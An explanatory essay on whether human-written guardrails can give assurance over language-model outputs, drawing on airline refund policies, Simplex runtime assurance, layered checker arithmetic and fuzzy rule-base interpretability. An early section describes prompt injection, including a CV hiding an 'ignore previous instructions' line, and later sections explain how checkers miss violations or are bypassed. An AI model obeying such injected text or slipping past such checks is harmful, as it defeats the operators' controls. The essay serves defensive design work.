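# Can hand-built rule layers give real assurance over large language model outputs?

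## Rule layers, language models and the meaning of assurance

A rule layer is a set of rules, written or approved by people, that inspects a language model's input, text or actions and can block, change or flag them. Developers put these layers around chatbots, content-moderation systems and customer-service assistants, and usually call them "guardrails". *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

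Rule layers are attractive because people can read them. A rule is a sentence or a few lines of code, while a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Critics reply that people may learn little about how the whole system behaves from reading the rules, so a rule layer can look transparent without giving good reason for confidence.

### How a language model produces text and actions

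A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again until the reply is complete. Training sets the numbers inside the network. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, such models learn to do tasks from data instead of from hand-written instructions. An airline's chatbot therefore contains no line of code about refunds that a programmer could correct.

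Developers steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before the conversation. The model receives these instructions, the customer's messages and any documents the application adds as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can mark a customer's text as data, and the database engine will never execute it as a command. A language model has no such boundary; he writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Security specialists call this prompt injection. David C thinks developers can reduce the risk but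 may never remove it.

Training models to favour the developer's instructions often works well. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on scenarios in which a lower-priority text contradicted a higher-priority instruction. Overall compliance with the higher-priority instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the scenarios that put the conflicting instruction in a tool's result. But even a perfect score is a frequency over the scenarios tested, whereas program code that forbids an action supports a claim about every input that reaches the code.

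Many models can also act by using functions that the developer describes to them, such as one that looks up a booking or one that pays a refund. To use a function, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names the function and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another request. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls over several steps.

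When a function runs on the developer's own machines, ordinary code therefore controls what happens between the request and its execution. OpenAI's *Function calling*, which lists issuing refunds among its example tools, advises developers to explain in the system prompt when the model should and should not use each function, and to move work from the model into code where they can. If the application already knows which order the customer means, the refund function should get the order number from the code rather than from the model, so that the model cannot supply the wrong one.

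### Where a rule layer can sit

The earliest place for a check is the incoming message. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support assistant that should not do mathematics homework. A check before the main model stops the run if the customer asks for homework help. In OpenAI's sample code, that check is itself a language model, which answers yes or no.

This makes it a model-based check, meaning its verdict depends on a trained model. A symbolic check uses ordinary program code or logic and gives the same verdict on the same input. Products sold as guardrails contain both kinds, sometimes in one system. Dong and colleagues observe that Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for sorting messages into user-defined categories, is not guaranteed to be reliable because its verdicts depend on how well the underlying model understands those categories. Hong, She and colleagues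 (2026) go further in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, arguing that only symbolic checks can rule out an action because nobody can reason formally about a language model's verdict.

A rule layer can also act on outgoing text by blocking a reply, redacting part of it or replacing it with a fixed template. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example from a maker of workflow software, instead applies rules to a language model's verdict on text that users submit. The model classifies each post as safe, for review or for blocking. Code then searches the post for banned keywords, email addresses and phone numbers, and any match changes the verdict to "block". In the sample run, the model passes a friendly product comment that contains an email address, and the code overrides it. The code keeps the model's reasoning with the override so that an auditor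 can see both.

The remaining place to apply rules is the tool call. OpenAI provides checks that run before a function executes and can reject the call with a message or halt the whole run. The application can also pause until a person approves, which OpenAI suggests for cancellations and other actions with side effects. For an airline, Hong and colleagues list checks such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it, blocking all other functions until the user has logged in, and having fixed code, not the model, ask the user to confirm. Where blocking seems too strong, a rule can allow the action and flag it in a log.

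### One rule written three ways

An airline assistant might have a single rule, that it gives no refund once the customer has flown any part of the trip. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which simulated customers write to an agent that can change reservations, has a version of this rule. The agent may cancel only a whole unflown trip, and the refund follows from the cancellation. The policy document states that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must. Barres, Dong and colleagues kept the airline setting in the successor test, *τ²-Bench* (2025). Hong and colleagues note that an agent in that test can still wrongly cancel a flight that has already taken place, because the rule is only in the prompt.

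Written as a prompt instruction, the rule might read, "Do not refund a booking if the customer has flown any part of it." To comply, the model has to look up the booking, check the status of each flight, apply the rule and refrain from calling the refund function. It does all of this by predicting tokens. If a customer writes that a supervisor has already approved an exception, that text is added to the same sequence, and its effect depends on how the developers trained the model.

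*As a text filter*, the rule searches each reply before the customer receives it. For example, a filter that blocks any reply with "refund" in the same sentence as "approved", "issued" or "processed" will block "I'm sorry, I can't get a refund approved for a trip you have partly flown", which applies the policy correctly, but pass "The money will be back on your card by Friday", which may break it. The words of the reply do not show whether the customer has flown, so the filter tests a proxy for what the airline cares about. If the refund function has already run, blocking the reply does not reverse the refund.

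*As a check on the refund function*, the rule is a few lines of code:

```
refund(booking):
    for each flight in booking:
        if flight.status == "flown":
            return "No refund: customer has flown part of this trip"
    pay(booking)
```

Payment for booking *b* goes ahead only if, for every flight *f* in *b*, status(*f*) ≠ flown. Nothing the customer types can change the outcome for a given booking, because the code takes the status from the database and ignores the conversation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against formally stated policies, relies on the same distinction between a well-formed request and a permitted one. A refund request can have a real booking number in the right format and still not be permitted, because permission depends on the state of the database and on what has happened before.

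*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes such a check inside τ²-Bench. Every tool call in that benchmark passes through one method, so replacing that method was enough to check each data-changing call against the rules and the current database. When a call was refused, the model received an ordinary error message. In paired runs, the agent made fewer wrongful changes and completed more tasks with the check. Including the policy in the prompt still has some use alongside the check, because the assistant can explain the policy to the customer at the start instead of running into the error first.

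### Interpretability, verifiability and assurance

People who praise rule layers as transparent tend to conflate several properties. One is interpretability. A rule base is all the rules of a system together with the definitions of their terms, and its interpretability is how well a given reader can understand what it does and predict its behaviour. This depends on the reader. The code above is clear to a programmer but less clear to the manager of a call centre. The prompt version is clear to both, although neither can predict from it how the assistant will respond to an insistent customer.

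A property is verifiable if someone can prove, by hand or by machine, that a system satisfies it. Proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Hong and colleagues class one agent benchmark's instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" as unverifiable because the benchmark never defines the word. They class the airline's rule about flown trips as verifiable. Such rules are uncommon in research. Of the 80 agent benchmarks the team reviewed, 61% had no safety or security requirements for the agent and another 24% had only goals with undefined terms.

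Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, resting on evidence and an argument that others can examine. For the airline, the claim could be that the assistant never refunds a trip the customer has partly flown. Three cases suggest that a rule base does not automatically provide assurance, even when people can read it or a machine has verified it.

Suppose first that the programmer simplifies the check to "no refund after the departure date". Anyone can understand that rule, and it takes a minute to prove that the code implements it. But the condition, meaning the test in the "if" part of the rule, now checks the date, while the policy depends on whether the customer flew. A customer whose flight the airline cancelled yesterday gets no refund, despite never having flown. Hong and colleagues discuss a real requirement that raises the same difficulty, which is that an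 agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code cannot recognise every way of asking, so they suggest that a developer could block the compensation functions until the customer's message exactly matches the word "compensation". They acknowledge that this is a trade-off. A customer who writes "I want something back for the delay" has asked, but the functions stay blocked. Even the better refund check has a similar gap. If the airline marks flights as flown overnight, a customer who lands at noon can obtain a refund at one o'clock even though every line of code works as its author intended.

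Suppose an airline has 40,000 rules covering fares, insurance, membership levels and national law, and a program proves that no booking can ever receive both "refund" and "no refund" as a verdict. No employee could read through the rules in a working year, but the proof still holds, so verifiability does not depend on interpretability. However, the proof establishes only that the rules are consistent, which would also be true of a rule base that refunded every customer.

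The last case is a correct rule that the system never runs. According to OpenAI, input checks in its agent software run only for the first agent in a chain. If a reception agent hands customers over to a refunds agent, an input check on the refunds agent does not run. OpenAI tells developers to put the validation next to the function that has the side effect. A check on the refund function would then run after a handover, but it would not cover other kinds of payout. The agent in *τ-bench*, for example, can also offer some customers compensation certificates worth $50 or $100 per passenger.

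A reader who understands every rule still needs to know that the conditions match the facts and that the checks run on every path. Some of this can come from reading, but some has to come from tests, proofs or records of the system in use.

### The sceptical argument

The case against rule layers has a simple structure.

Premise 1: Trust in a rule layer rests on people reading its rules.

Premise 2: Rule bases become unreadable as they grow.

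Premise 3: Covering a language model's outputs needs many rules.

Conclusion: A rule layer large enough to cover a language model's outputs cannot earn the trust that people place in it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny at least one premise. Showing that a premise is false would remove this objection, but it would not show that any particular layer gives assurance, because even a rule base of three readable rules can test the wrong condition or fail to run.

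The first premise is attractive because readability is the main reason people give for preferring rules to a trained model. The example of the airline with 40,000 rules shows how someone might deny it. If a machine can prove the property that matters, people can leave most of the rules unread, as long as they read the property and have grounds to trust the prover. This leaves open whether the properties that machines can prove are the ones that matter.

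The way rules interact supports the second premise. The policy in *τ-bench* lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, but it also forbids cancelling a trip after the customer has used part of it. Both rules apply to a customer who booked last night and flew the first leg this morning, and the reader has to work out that the prohibition takes precedence. Each added rule can create more such conflicts with existing rules. Someone might object that the number of rules matters less than their structure, since a thousand rules that never apply to the same case are no harder to follow than one rule at a time.

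The third premise looks strongest for text. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase the same request. Hong and colleagues add that writing down a full set of verifiable requirements is far harder for general-purpose agents, which have open-ended tasks and broad access to tools, than for an agent with one job. The way to deny the premise is to write rules that cover the effects of outputs instead of the outputs themselves. The airline agent in the test by Barres and colleagues can write an unlimited number of sentences, but only six of its functions change the database.

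## The argument for putting a simple checker around an untrusted system

Safety engineers had an answer to the sceptical argument before language models existed. To protect a machine run by a complex controller, they build a second, much simpler controller, show that it keeps the machine out of danger, and add a switch that gives it control before the complex one can do harm. If this works, the rules only have to cover a few physical quantities, not everything the complex controller might do wrong, and people can trust the whole system without understanding that controller.

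*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no information about why the jet was diving, so it would have made the same manoeuvre if a neural network had been flying.

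### How the Simplex architecture works

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. In this design, a decision module chooses between a complex controller, which normally flies the aircraft, and a safety controller. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the decision module and the safety controller in advance, while the complex controller can remain uncertified.

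Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres and is descending at 200 metres per second, and its safety controller has a recovery manoeuvre that slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The aircraft then needs five seconds to level out and loses 200² / (2 × 40) = 500 metres. More generally, an aircraft descending at speed *v* loses *v*² / (2*a*) metres if the recovery slows it at rate *a*, so it is safe only while its height is at least 300 + *v*² / (2*a*).

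Ten times a second, the decision module takes the complex controller's proposed command and calculates where the aircraft would be a tenth of a second later. At 810 metres, a command to continue the dive would bring the aircraft to 790. A recovery from there would bottom out at 290 metres, which is too low. The module therefore discards the command and hands over to the safety controller at 810 metres, and the aircraft levels out at 310.

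At 790 metres the aircraft has broken no rule, but at that speed it can no longer avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between allowed states and safe ones. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but cannot stop in time. A good checker has to enforce the boundary of the safe states, because once the aircraft reaches the boundary of the allowed ones, it is too late to prevent a violation.

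The guarantee follows by induction. The aircraft starts in a safe state. At each step the module either passes a command that leads to another safe state or hands over to the safety controller, which keeps the aircraft in safe states from then on. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

The proof depends on how well the equations describe the aircraft. If ice on the wings cut the recovery rate from 40 to 30, the aircraft would lose 667 metres in the same manoeuvre and descend to 143 metres. Engineers add buffers for this reason, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a large enough gap between model and aircraft invalidates the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the checking code to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults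 in the complex controller, not against faults in the safety controller or the decision module. *S3A* (2012) describes one remedy, which is to put the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip so that malware in the complex controller cannot reach them.

In some versions, even the safety controller can be untrusted. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of that controller with checks during operation, so safety depends entirely on the checks. In designs of this kind, the safety controller proposes a complete recovery path, and the monitor tests the path before the system relies on it. If the next proposal fails, the system follows the last path that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks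 sometimes produced unsafe commands.

ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, applies this idea. Its first version was based on Simplex, and the second also allows other kinds of filter. Hobbs and colleagues regard this approach as a near-term route to certifying controllers that engineers cannot verify directly. The standard's architecture allows several recovery functions, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Each may be simple, but they can conflict. An aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area might have to climb across the boundary, so somebody has to decide in advance which violation matters more.

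### Guards around AI components

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), where they call the checker a "guard". They start from the premise that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but nobody knows exactly how a trained network works. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they recommend treating the network as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs. They call this the safe use of AI and contrast it with attempts to build safe AI, which they think provide "little credible assurance".

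A guard has to be more dependable than the thing it guards. For this reason, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of the guards in its main example and allows it only in a sensor, because a learned guard might be impossible to verify. But the guard still depends on the information it receives. In a self-driving car, a proved rule about braking distances gives no protection if the trained perception system misses the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, say that the dependability view they hold allows no assurance that such a system's picture of the world is accurate.

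Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a system built mostly out of a language model cannot be dependable without external checks, but they expect many of those checks to involve more AI. They think it is hard even to specify what counts as a correct answer for a general-purpose assistant. So two of the strongest advocates of guards do not claim that the aviation argument applies fully to a chatbot, since it applies only where its premises hold.

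### Five premises and three examples

Put generally, the argument is that an untrusted system cannot cause a specified harm if all of these are true:

1. The checker sees the variables on which the harm depends.
2. It can compute the limit of safe behaviour from those variables.
3. A safe fallback exists for when the system would cross the limit.
4. The checker is small enough to verify.
5. Nothing reaches the world without passing the checker.

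The table applies them to an aircraft's altitude limit, the airline's refund function and a chatbot that gives medical advice in ordinary prose.

| Premise | Altitude limit | Refund function | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the variables | Mostly: height, speed, terrain map | Yes, if the database is current | No: it has the conversation, not the patient |
| Can compute the limit | Yes, from the physics of a pull-up | Yes, from each flight's status | Only for fragments, such as a maximum dose |
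| Has a safe fallback | Usually: level the wings and climb | Usually: refuse and pass to staff | Sometimes: a refusal can delay urgent care |
| Is small enough to verify | Yes | Yes, a few lines of code | Not if it must judge the whole answer |
| Has no way round it | Yes, unless the pilot switches it off | Only if every payout has a check | Yes, if the application holds replies back |

The altitude limit works well but not perfectly, and most of its problems come from outside the rule itself. Auto GCAS relies on stored terrain data and the navigation system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation unit could make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. They put "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last. The recovery must not start during a landing or while the jet is refuelling in the air, because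 a sudden climb then would cause an accident. Levelling the wings and climbing is usually a safe fallback, but the designers had to write down the exceptions.

The fallback is easier for refunds than for aircraft, because a refund can safely wait while a clerk looks at the case. Refusing may deny a customer money they are owed, but staff can correct the mistake later. As in the airline example, the weak points are a status field that lags behind the flight and payouts that use another function.

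A version of the difference between allowed and safe states also arises here. An agent might issue ten compensation certificates that are each within the limit for a single certificate but together total far more than the airline intended to give. A check on individual certificates cannot prevent this unless it keeps a running total.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) states similar premises explicitly. It describes a control layer for agents that manage cloud computers, in which the model proposes an action and ordinary code checks the proposal against policy and the real state of the machines. The safety results assume that every change passes through this layer and that the context it examines is complete. Whether those assumptions hold depends on the company's systems. The results give no protection if, for example, an old script can still delete a database without going through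 the layer.

Medical advice fails to meet nearly every premise of this argument. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take two paracetamol tablets every four hours. With 500 mg tablets, that comes to 6 grams a day, well above the usual adult maximum of 4 grams. The sum is easy, but the reply may not give the strength of the tablets, and the person may have liver disease or may already be taking a cold remedy that contains the same drug. A checker able to judge all of this would need to understand both medicine and the conversation, which would make it another complex system that needs checking. (The section on rules that test text discusses such failures further.) The only premise that is easy to satisfy is that nothing bypasses the checker, because an application can hold back each reply until the check finishes, but this helps little if the checker cannot recognise bad advice.

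Writing rules for effects instead of outputs keeps the rule base small for refunds, but it does not help with advice, where the harm comes from the words themselves.

### The arithmetic of layering

A checker that falls short of these premises can still reduce harm. Developers often describe the benefit as a multiplication. If every forbidden output that gets through does harm, then

P(harm) = P(violation) × P(miss given violation).

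If 1 in 100 outputs violates a rule and the checker misses 1 in 20 violations, the chance of harm is 1 in 2,000 per output. An assistant that produces a million replies a year would let through 500 violations instead of 10,000.

The formula is sound, but the miss rate has to be measured on violations like those the model really produces. Developers may instead measure it on a collection of test prompts. Suppose a fifth of the real violations are of a kind missing from the collection, and the checker misses all of those and 1 in 20 of the others. The measured miss rate would still be 0.05, but the true rate would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24. The chance of harm would then be about 1 in 417, almost five times the estimate.

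Real violations are also slow to collect. To support a miss rate of at most 1 in 20 with 95% confidence, a developer needs to test the checker on 59 violations and have it catch them all, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If 1 output in 100 is a violation, finding 59 means labelling about 5,900 outputs, and the developer has to start again if a new model makes different mistakes. An attacker can also raise the miss rate above the measured one by searching for outputs the checker misses.

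If a second checker also misses 1 violation in 20, multiplying the two miss rates gives a combined rate of 1 in 400 and a chance of harm of 1 in 40,000. These figures are right only if the second checker catches 19 out of 20 of the violations that the first one missed. Two text filters that both lack access to the booking database may well miss the same wrongful refund, in which case the second adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying failure rates "simplistic" because nobody can validate the assumption that the components fail independently.

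Developing the checker separately from the system it checks may help. A telecommunications engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wants different AI systems to generate the code and the guardrails around it, for the same reason that developers should not be the only testers of their own work. This is a sensible precaution, but two models trained on similar data could still misread a policy in the same way.

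He and Yu tested two checks in sequence. In their benchmark, the policy rules blocked 93% of the unsafe proposals, and a second check, which compared each proposal with the model's stated justification, rejected the remaining 7%. No unsafe action ran, and the median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. But the team was testing its own prototype on its own benchmark, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the checks would handle kinds of proposals the benchmark lacks.

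When violations are rare, a checker can block more acceptable outputs than violations. If 20 of 2,000 outputs are violations, a checker that catches 19 of them and wrongly blocks 1 in 50 acceptable outputs will block about 40 acceptable outputs. Roughly two-thirds of its blocks are then mistakes. False alarms may lead people to turn a safety system off. Auto GCAS automatically pulls a plane up to keep it from hitting the ground, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Engineers therefore tuned the system to act only about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

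### A verifier behind every neural network

The most forceful recent case for such a checker is Kong, Zhang and Liu's *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026). It argues that every output of a neural network should be checked symbolically when people can specify hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

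The main example is Sudoku. A program can check a finished grid in under a microsecond by looking for repeated digits, while finding the solution may take a long search. One network, SATNet, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer starting digits. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved only 89.5% of the harder puzzles even with thousands of attempts at each one.

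Kong and colleagues therefore propose a loop in which a neural network generates a grid and a symbolic verifier either accepts it or returns a specific error, such as two 5s in row 3. The network then tries again with the error added to its input. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over and either finds a valid grid or proves that none exists. The verifier or the solver determines every final result, and both are sound symbolic procedures, so the loop cannot output an invalid grid, however bad the network is.

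The proof is correct, but Sudoku is an unusually favorable example. By the paper's own figures, the network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a good conventional solver finishes the hardest ones in about 42 microseconds. The fallback is more than 200 times faster than the network and always right, so there is no reason to use the network. Companies use language models for work that no conventional solver can do, so the fallback is usually a refusal or a fixed message, which follows the rules but doesn't complete the task.

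The paper's evidence from other fields is mixed because not all the checkers are sound. In theorem proving, the Lean proof checker accepts only valid proofs. One system proved 95.08% of a set of test problems and left the rest unsolved, with no false theorems accepted. For code generation, the paper cites a rise from 80% to 91% when the model tests its own programs, but these tests are unsound because a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Retrying against an unsound check can even be harmful. If a checker misses 1 bad answer in 20 and its misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten bad attempts will get through.

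One of the four objections Kong and colleagues answer is that larger models will learn the constraints by themselves. They reply partly that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants, which is weak evidence now that several generations of models have followed. Their better reply is that without a verifier, the user of a model that is right 99.9% of the time still cannot tell whether a given answer is one of the exceptions. Oddly, they also say that a purely neural system with under 1% violations on unfamiliar puzzles would refute their thesis. This concedes more than their argument requires, because such a system would still not certify any single answer.

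Another objection is that a language model can call a solver when it needs one. Kong and colleagues reply that a model may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly or ignore the result. They propose making the check compulsory and giving the model no way to override it. This addresses skipped calls and ignored results, but the solver can still return a correct answer to a wrongly translated problem.

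The same difficulty affects their reply to people who would use language models to verify answers or translate ordinary language into logic. They reject a learned judge as the final verifier because it will sometimes accept bad answers. They welcome translation as long as a sound checker examines the result, but that checker certifies only the formula, not the sentence it came from.

The most important objection for chatbots is that real constraints are messy. Kong and colleagues reply that partial certification is better than none. They give the example of drug discovery, where code can enforce the known rules of chemistry while a network estimates toxicity. That seems right, but the assurance covers only the chemistry, so a molecule that satisfies every rule of valence can still be toxic.

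## Why fuzzy rule bases become harder to understand as they grow

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that rule bases become unreadable as they grow. Much of the research on this concerns fuzzy systems, which engineers have used since the 1970s to control machines and support decisions. Their rules contain ordinary words such as "high" and "low", and researchers long promoted these systems as a readable alternative to neural networks. Some of the sharpest criticism of that claim has come from researchers who work on fuzzy systems.

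### How a fuzzy rule base works

An ordinary rule's condition is either true or false. For example, a rule that switches on a fan above 25 °C does nothing at 24.9 °C and switches the fan on at 25.1 °C. A fuzzy rule's condition can also be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. A curve called a membership function gives the degree for each possible value.

Nasiri, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Comparing Methods for Knowledge-Driven and Data-Driven Fuzzy Modeling*, built such a system for dyeing polyester. It predicts how deep the colour will be from the temperature, the time in the bath and the concentration of the dye. The measure of depth is the ratio of the light that the cloth absorbs to the light that it scatters. The terms are bell-shaped curves, so a temperature *x* belongs to a term with centre *c* and width *s* to the degree

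exp(−(*x* − *c*)² / (2*s*²)).

The curve for "medium" temperature is centred at 117 °C and has a width of 3 °C. A bath at 117 °C is medium to degree 1, one at 120 °C to degree 0.61 and one at 123 °C to degree 0.14. The "medium" and "high" curves overlap, so a bath at 120 °C is also high to degree 0.08.

The system has eight rules, written from expert knowledge. Hüllermeier (2017) later used them in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* to illustrate how experts write fuzzy rules. "Any" marks an input that the rule does not use.

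| Rule | Temperature | Time | Concentration | Colour depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | very low |
| 2 | medium | any | high | high |
| 3 | high | any | low | medium |
| 4 | low | high | low | very low |
| 5 | high | any | high | very high |
| 6 | medium | low | high | medium |
| 7 | medium | high | high | high |
| 8 | low | low | high | low |

To turn the rules into a prediction, a program first calculates the degree to which each condition holds. It then gives each rule a single degree, commonly the lowest among its conditions. Finally it combines the outputs of all the rules. Núñez and Babuška, in *Construction of Fuzzy Systems*, give a simple method for rules whose outputs are single numbers, which is to take a weighted average:

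*y* = (*w*₁*b*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*b*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *w* is the degree to which a rule holds and *b* is its output. In the dyeing system, the centres of the output terms are 0 for "very low", 4.11 for "low", 12.8 for "medium", 19.3 for "high" and 29.8 for "very high". (Nasiri and colleagues combined whole output curves instead of single numbers, but the principle is similar.)

Suppose a dyer runs a bath at 117 °C for 12 minutes with a concentration of 6%. Rules 2 and 6 both hold to degree 0.99, and no other rule holds to more than 0.1. The weighted average is 15.6.

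### What the eight rules leave open

For that bath, rule 2 gives a high colour depth and rule 6 gives a medium one. Rule 6 has the same conditions as rule 2 plus one more, that the time is low. A reader might take rule 6 for an exception that overrides rule 2 and expect 12.8, but the weighted average gives 15.6. Another common method uses only the rule with the highest degree. An extra condition cannot raise a rule's degree, so under this method rule 6 can at best tie with rule 2. If ties go to the earlier rule, the prediction is 19.3.

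The highest of these three answers is 50% larger than the lowest, and all three are consistent with the same eight sentences. To know which one the system will give, a reader has to know the combination method, which is in the program, not in the rules.

Rule 7 is logically redundant, because every bath that satisfies it also satisfies rule 2 and both rules give "high". But an engineer who deleted it to tidy up would change the system's predictions, because a weighted average counts "high" twice when both rules hold. If the dyer leaves the cloth in for 28 minutes, the prediction is 16.8 with rule 7 and 16.3 without it.

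The rules also leave gaps. Three terms for temperature, two for time and three for concentration make 18 combinations, and the eight rules cover only nine of them. No rule uses medium concentration, although the system has a curve for it. At 117 °C and 12 minutes, a bath with a concentration of 3% satisfies no rule to a degree above 0.1. The formula still returns 11.6, because it divides by the sum of the weights, however small they are. The output does not show how well any rule fitted the case.

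A patient reader can find all these problems by hand in a set of eight rules, and a program can find most of them faster. They matter more as a rule base grows because they arise from interactions between rules rather than within any single one, and each new rule can interact with all the earlier ones.

### How fast the number of rules grows

The obvious way to avoid gaps is to write one rule for every combination of terms. If there are *n* inputs with *m* terms each, this full grid has

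*m*ⁿ rules.

A rule base that covers every combination of terms needs 27 rules for three inputs with three terms each, 243 for five inputs and 59,049 for ten. At ten seconds per rule, reading 59,049 rules would take about four working weeks. Varshney and Torra (2022), in *Literature Review of the Recent Trends and Applications*, give an example with ten inputs and five to seven terms each. Covering every combination would take about 10 million rules with five terms per input and about 282 million with seven.

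A full grid for the dyeing problem would have 18 rules. The eight-rule version is shorter because three of its rules leave out the time and none covers medium concentration. These omissions also produced the overlaps and gaps. In a full grid, exactly one rule matches each combination of terms. A rule with fewer conditions covers more combinations, so it overlaps with more of the other rules. A short rule base can therefore take more effort per rule to understand than a long one.

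Hüllermeier attributes the growth to the flat structure of fuzzy rule bases. Each rule covers a small box in the space of possible inputs, and a flat list of rules cannot express, for example, that two inputs matter only through their combined effect. He expects the number of rules to grow exponentially, or nearly so, even when a program places the boxes where the data are instead of on a grid.

Hierarchical fuzzy systems are the standard remedy. If the output depends on *y* and *z* only through some intermediate quantity, then *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *g*(*x*, *h*(*y*, *z*)), and a designer can write one small table for *h* and another for *g*. With three terms for everything, each table has nine rules, which makes 18 instead of 27. Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, give the general formula for systems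 in which every table has two inputs:

(*n* − 1)*m*² rules.

Arranging ten inputs in a hierarchy of two-input tables reduces the number of rules from 59,049 to 81, but it also limits what the rules can express. For three inputs, a single 27-rule table with three possible outputs can express 3²⁷ different behaviours, while two nine-rule tables can express at most 3¹⁸. So for a given arrangement of the inputs, the hierarchy cannot express at least 19,682 of every 19,683 behaviours. It works only if the problem has the structure the designer gives it.

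### From an assumed virtue to a design goal

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, divide the field's history into three periods. From 1965 to 1990, researchers mostly wrote small rule bases from expert knowledge. They took interpretability for granted and published little about it. In the 1990s they turned to programs that extract rules from data, because expert knowledge was not enough for complex systems. Accuracy rose, but the rules became so complicated that people could rarely read them easily. After 2000, researchers began to treat interpretability as something to define, measure and trade against accuracy. The number of papers on it grew until 2009 and had fallen back to its 2003 level by 2012. Still, Varshney and Torra count 101 papers on interpretable fuzzy systems at the main IEEE fuzzy-systems conference between 2010 and 2021, more than on any of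 the seven other topics they surveyed.

Alonso and colleagues distinguish between two parts of interpretability. Readability depends on how much a person has to take in, such as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Comprehensibility depends on meaning. If a rule uses the term "high temperature", the reader has their own concept of high temperature, while the system represents it as a curve. The reader understands the rule correctly only if the concept and the curve cover roughly the same temperatures.

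The dyeing study shows that a rule base can lose comprehensibility without growing much. As well as using hand-written rules, Nasiri and colleagues had a program learn rules from 120 measurements for each of seven dyes. The learned rules were far more accurate. For one blue dye, their typical error was 1.28, against 3.37 for the hand-written rules. There were not many more of them, between 8 and 13 per dye. For one brown dye, the program produced eight, the same number as in the hand-written set.

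However, the learned terms often made little chemical sense. For one yellow dye, the colour peaks at about 110 °C and further heating has no significant effect, yet the program centred its "low" temperature on 110.1 °C. A dyer who read "if the temperature is low" would wrongly picture a cool bath. The learned models could also predict paler cloth from a hotter or longer bath, although in the measurements more heat, time or dye always gave a deeper colour. The rules were even harder to interpret because each one ended in a formula instead of a word.

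Problems like these are part of Hüllermeier's wider case against what he calls "the myth of interpretability". When a program learns a fuzzy model from data, it places the curves wherever they reduce the error, so a few unusual measurements can move them, and the resulting curves may not match any word. Showing users the curves may overwhelm them with technical detail, but words can replace the curves only if they describe them accurately. He concludes that fuzzy models learned from data are no easier to interpret than other models and are often harder.

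He makes an exception for models that experts write themselves. He accepts that these can be assumed to be understandable, because they are usually small and the expert already has the content in mind. When a program learns the model, the person using it hasn't written it.

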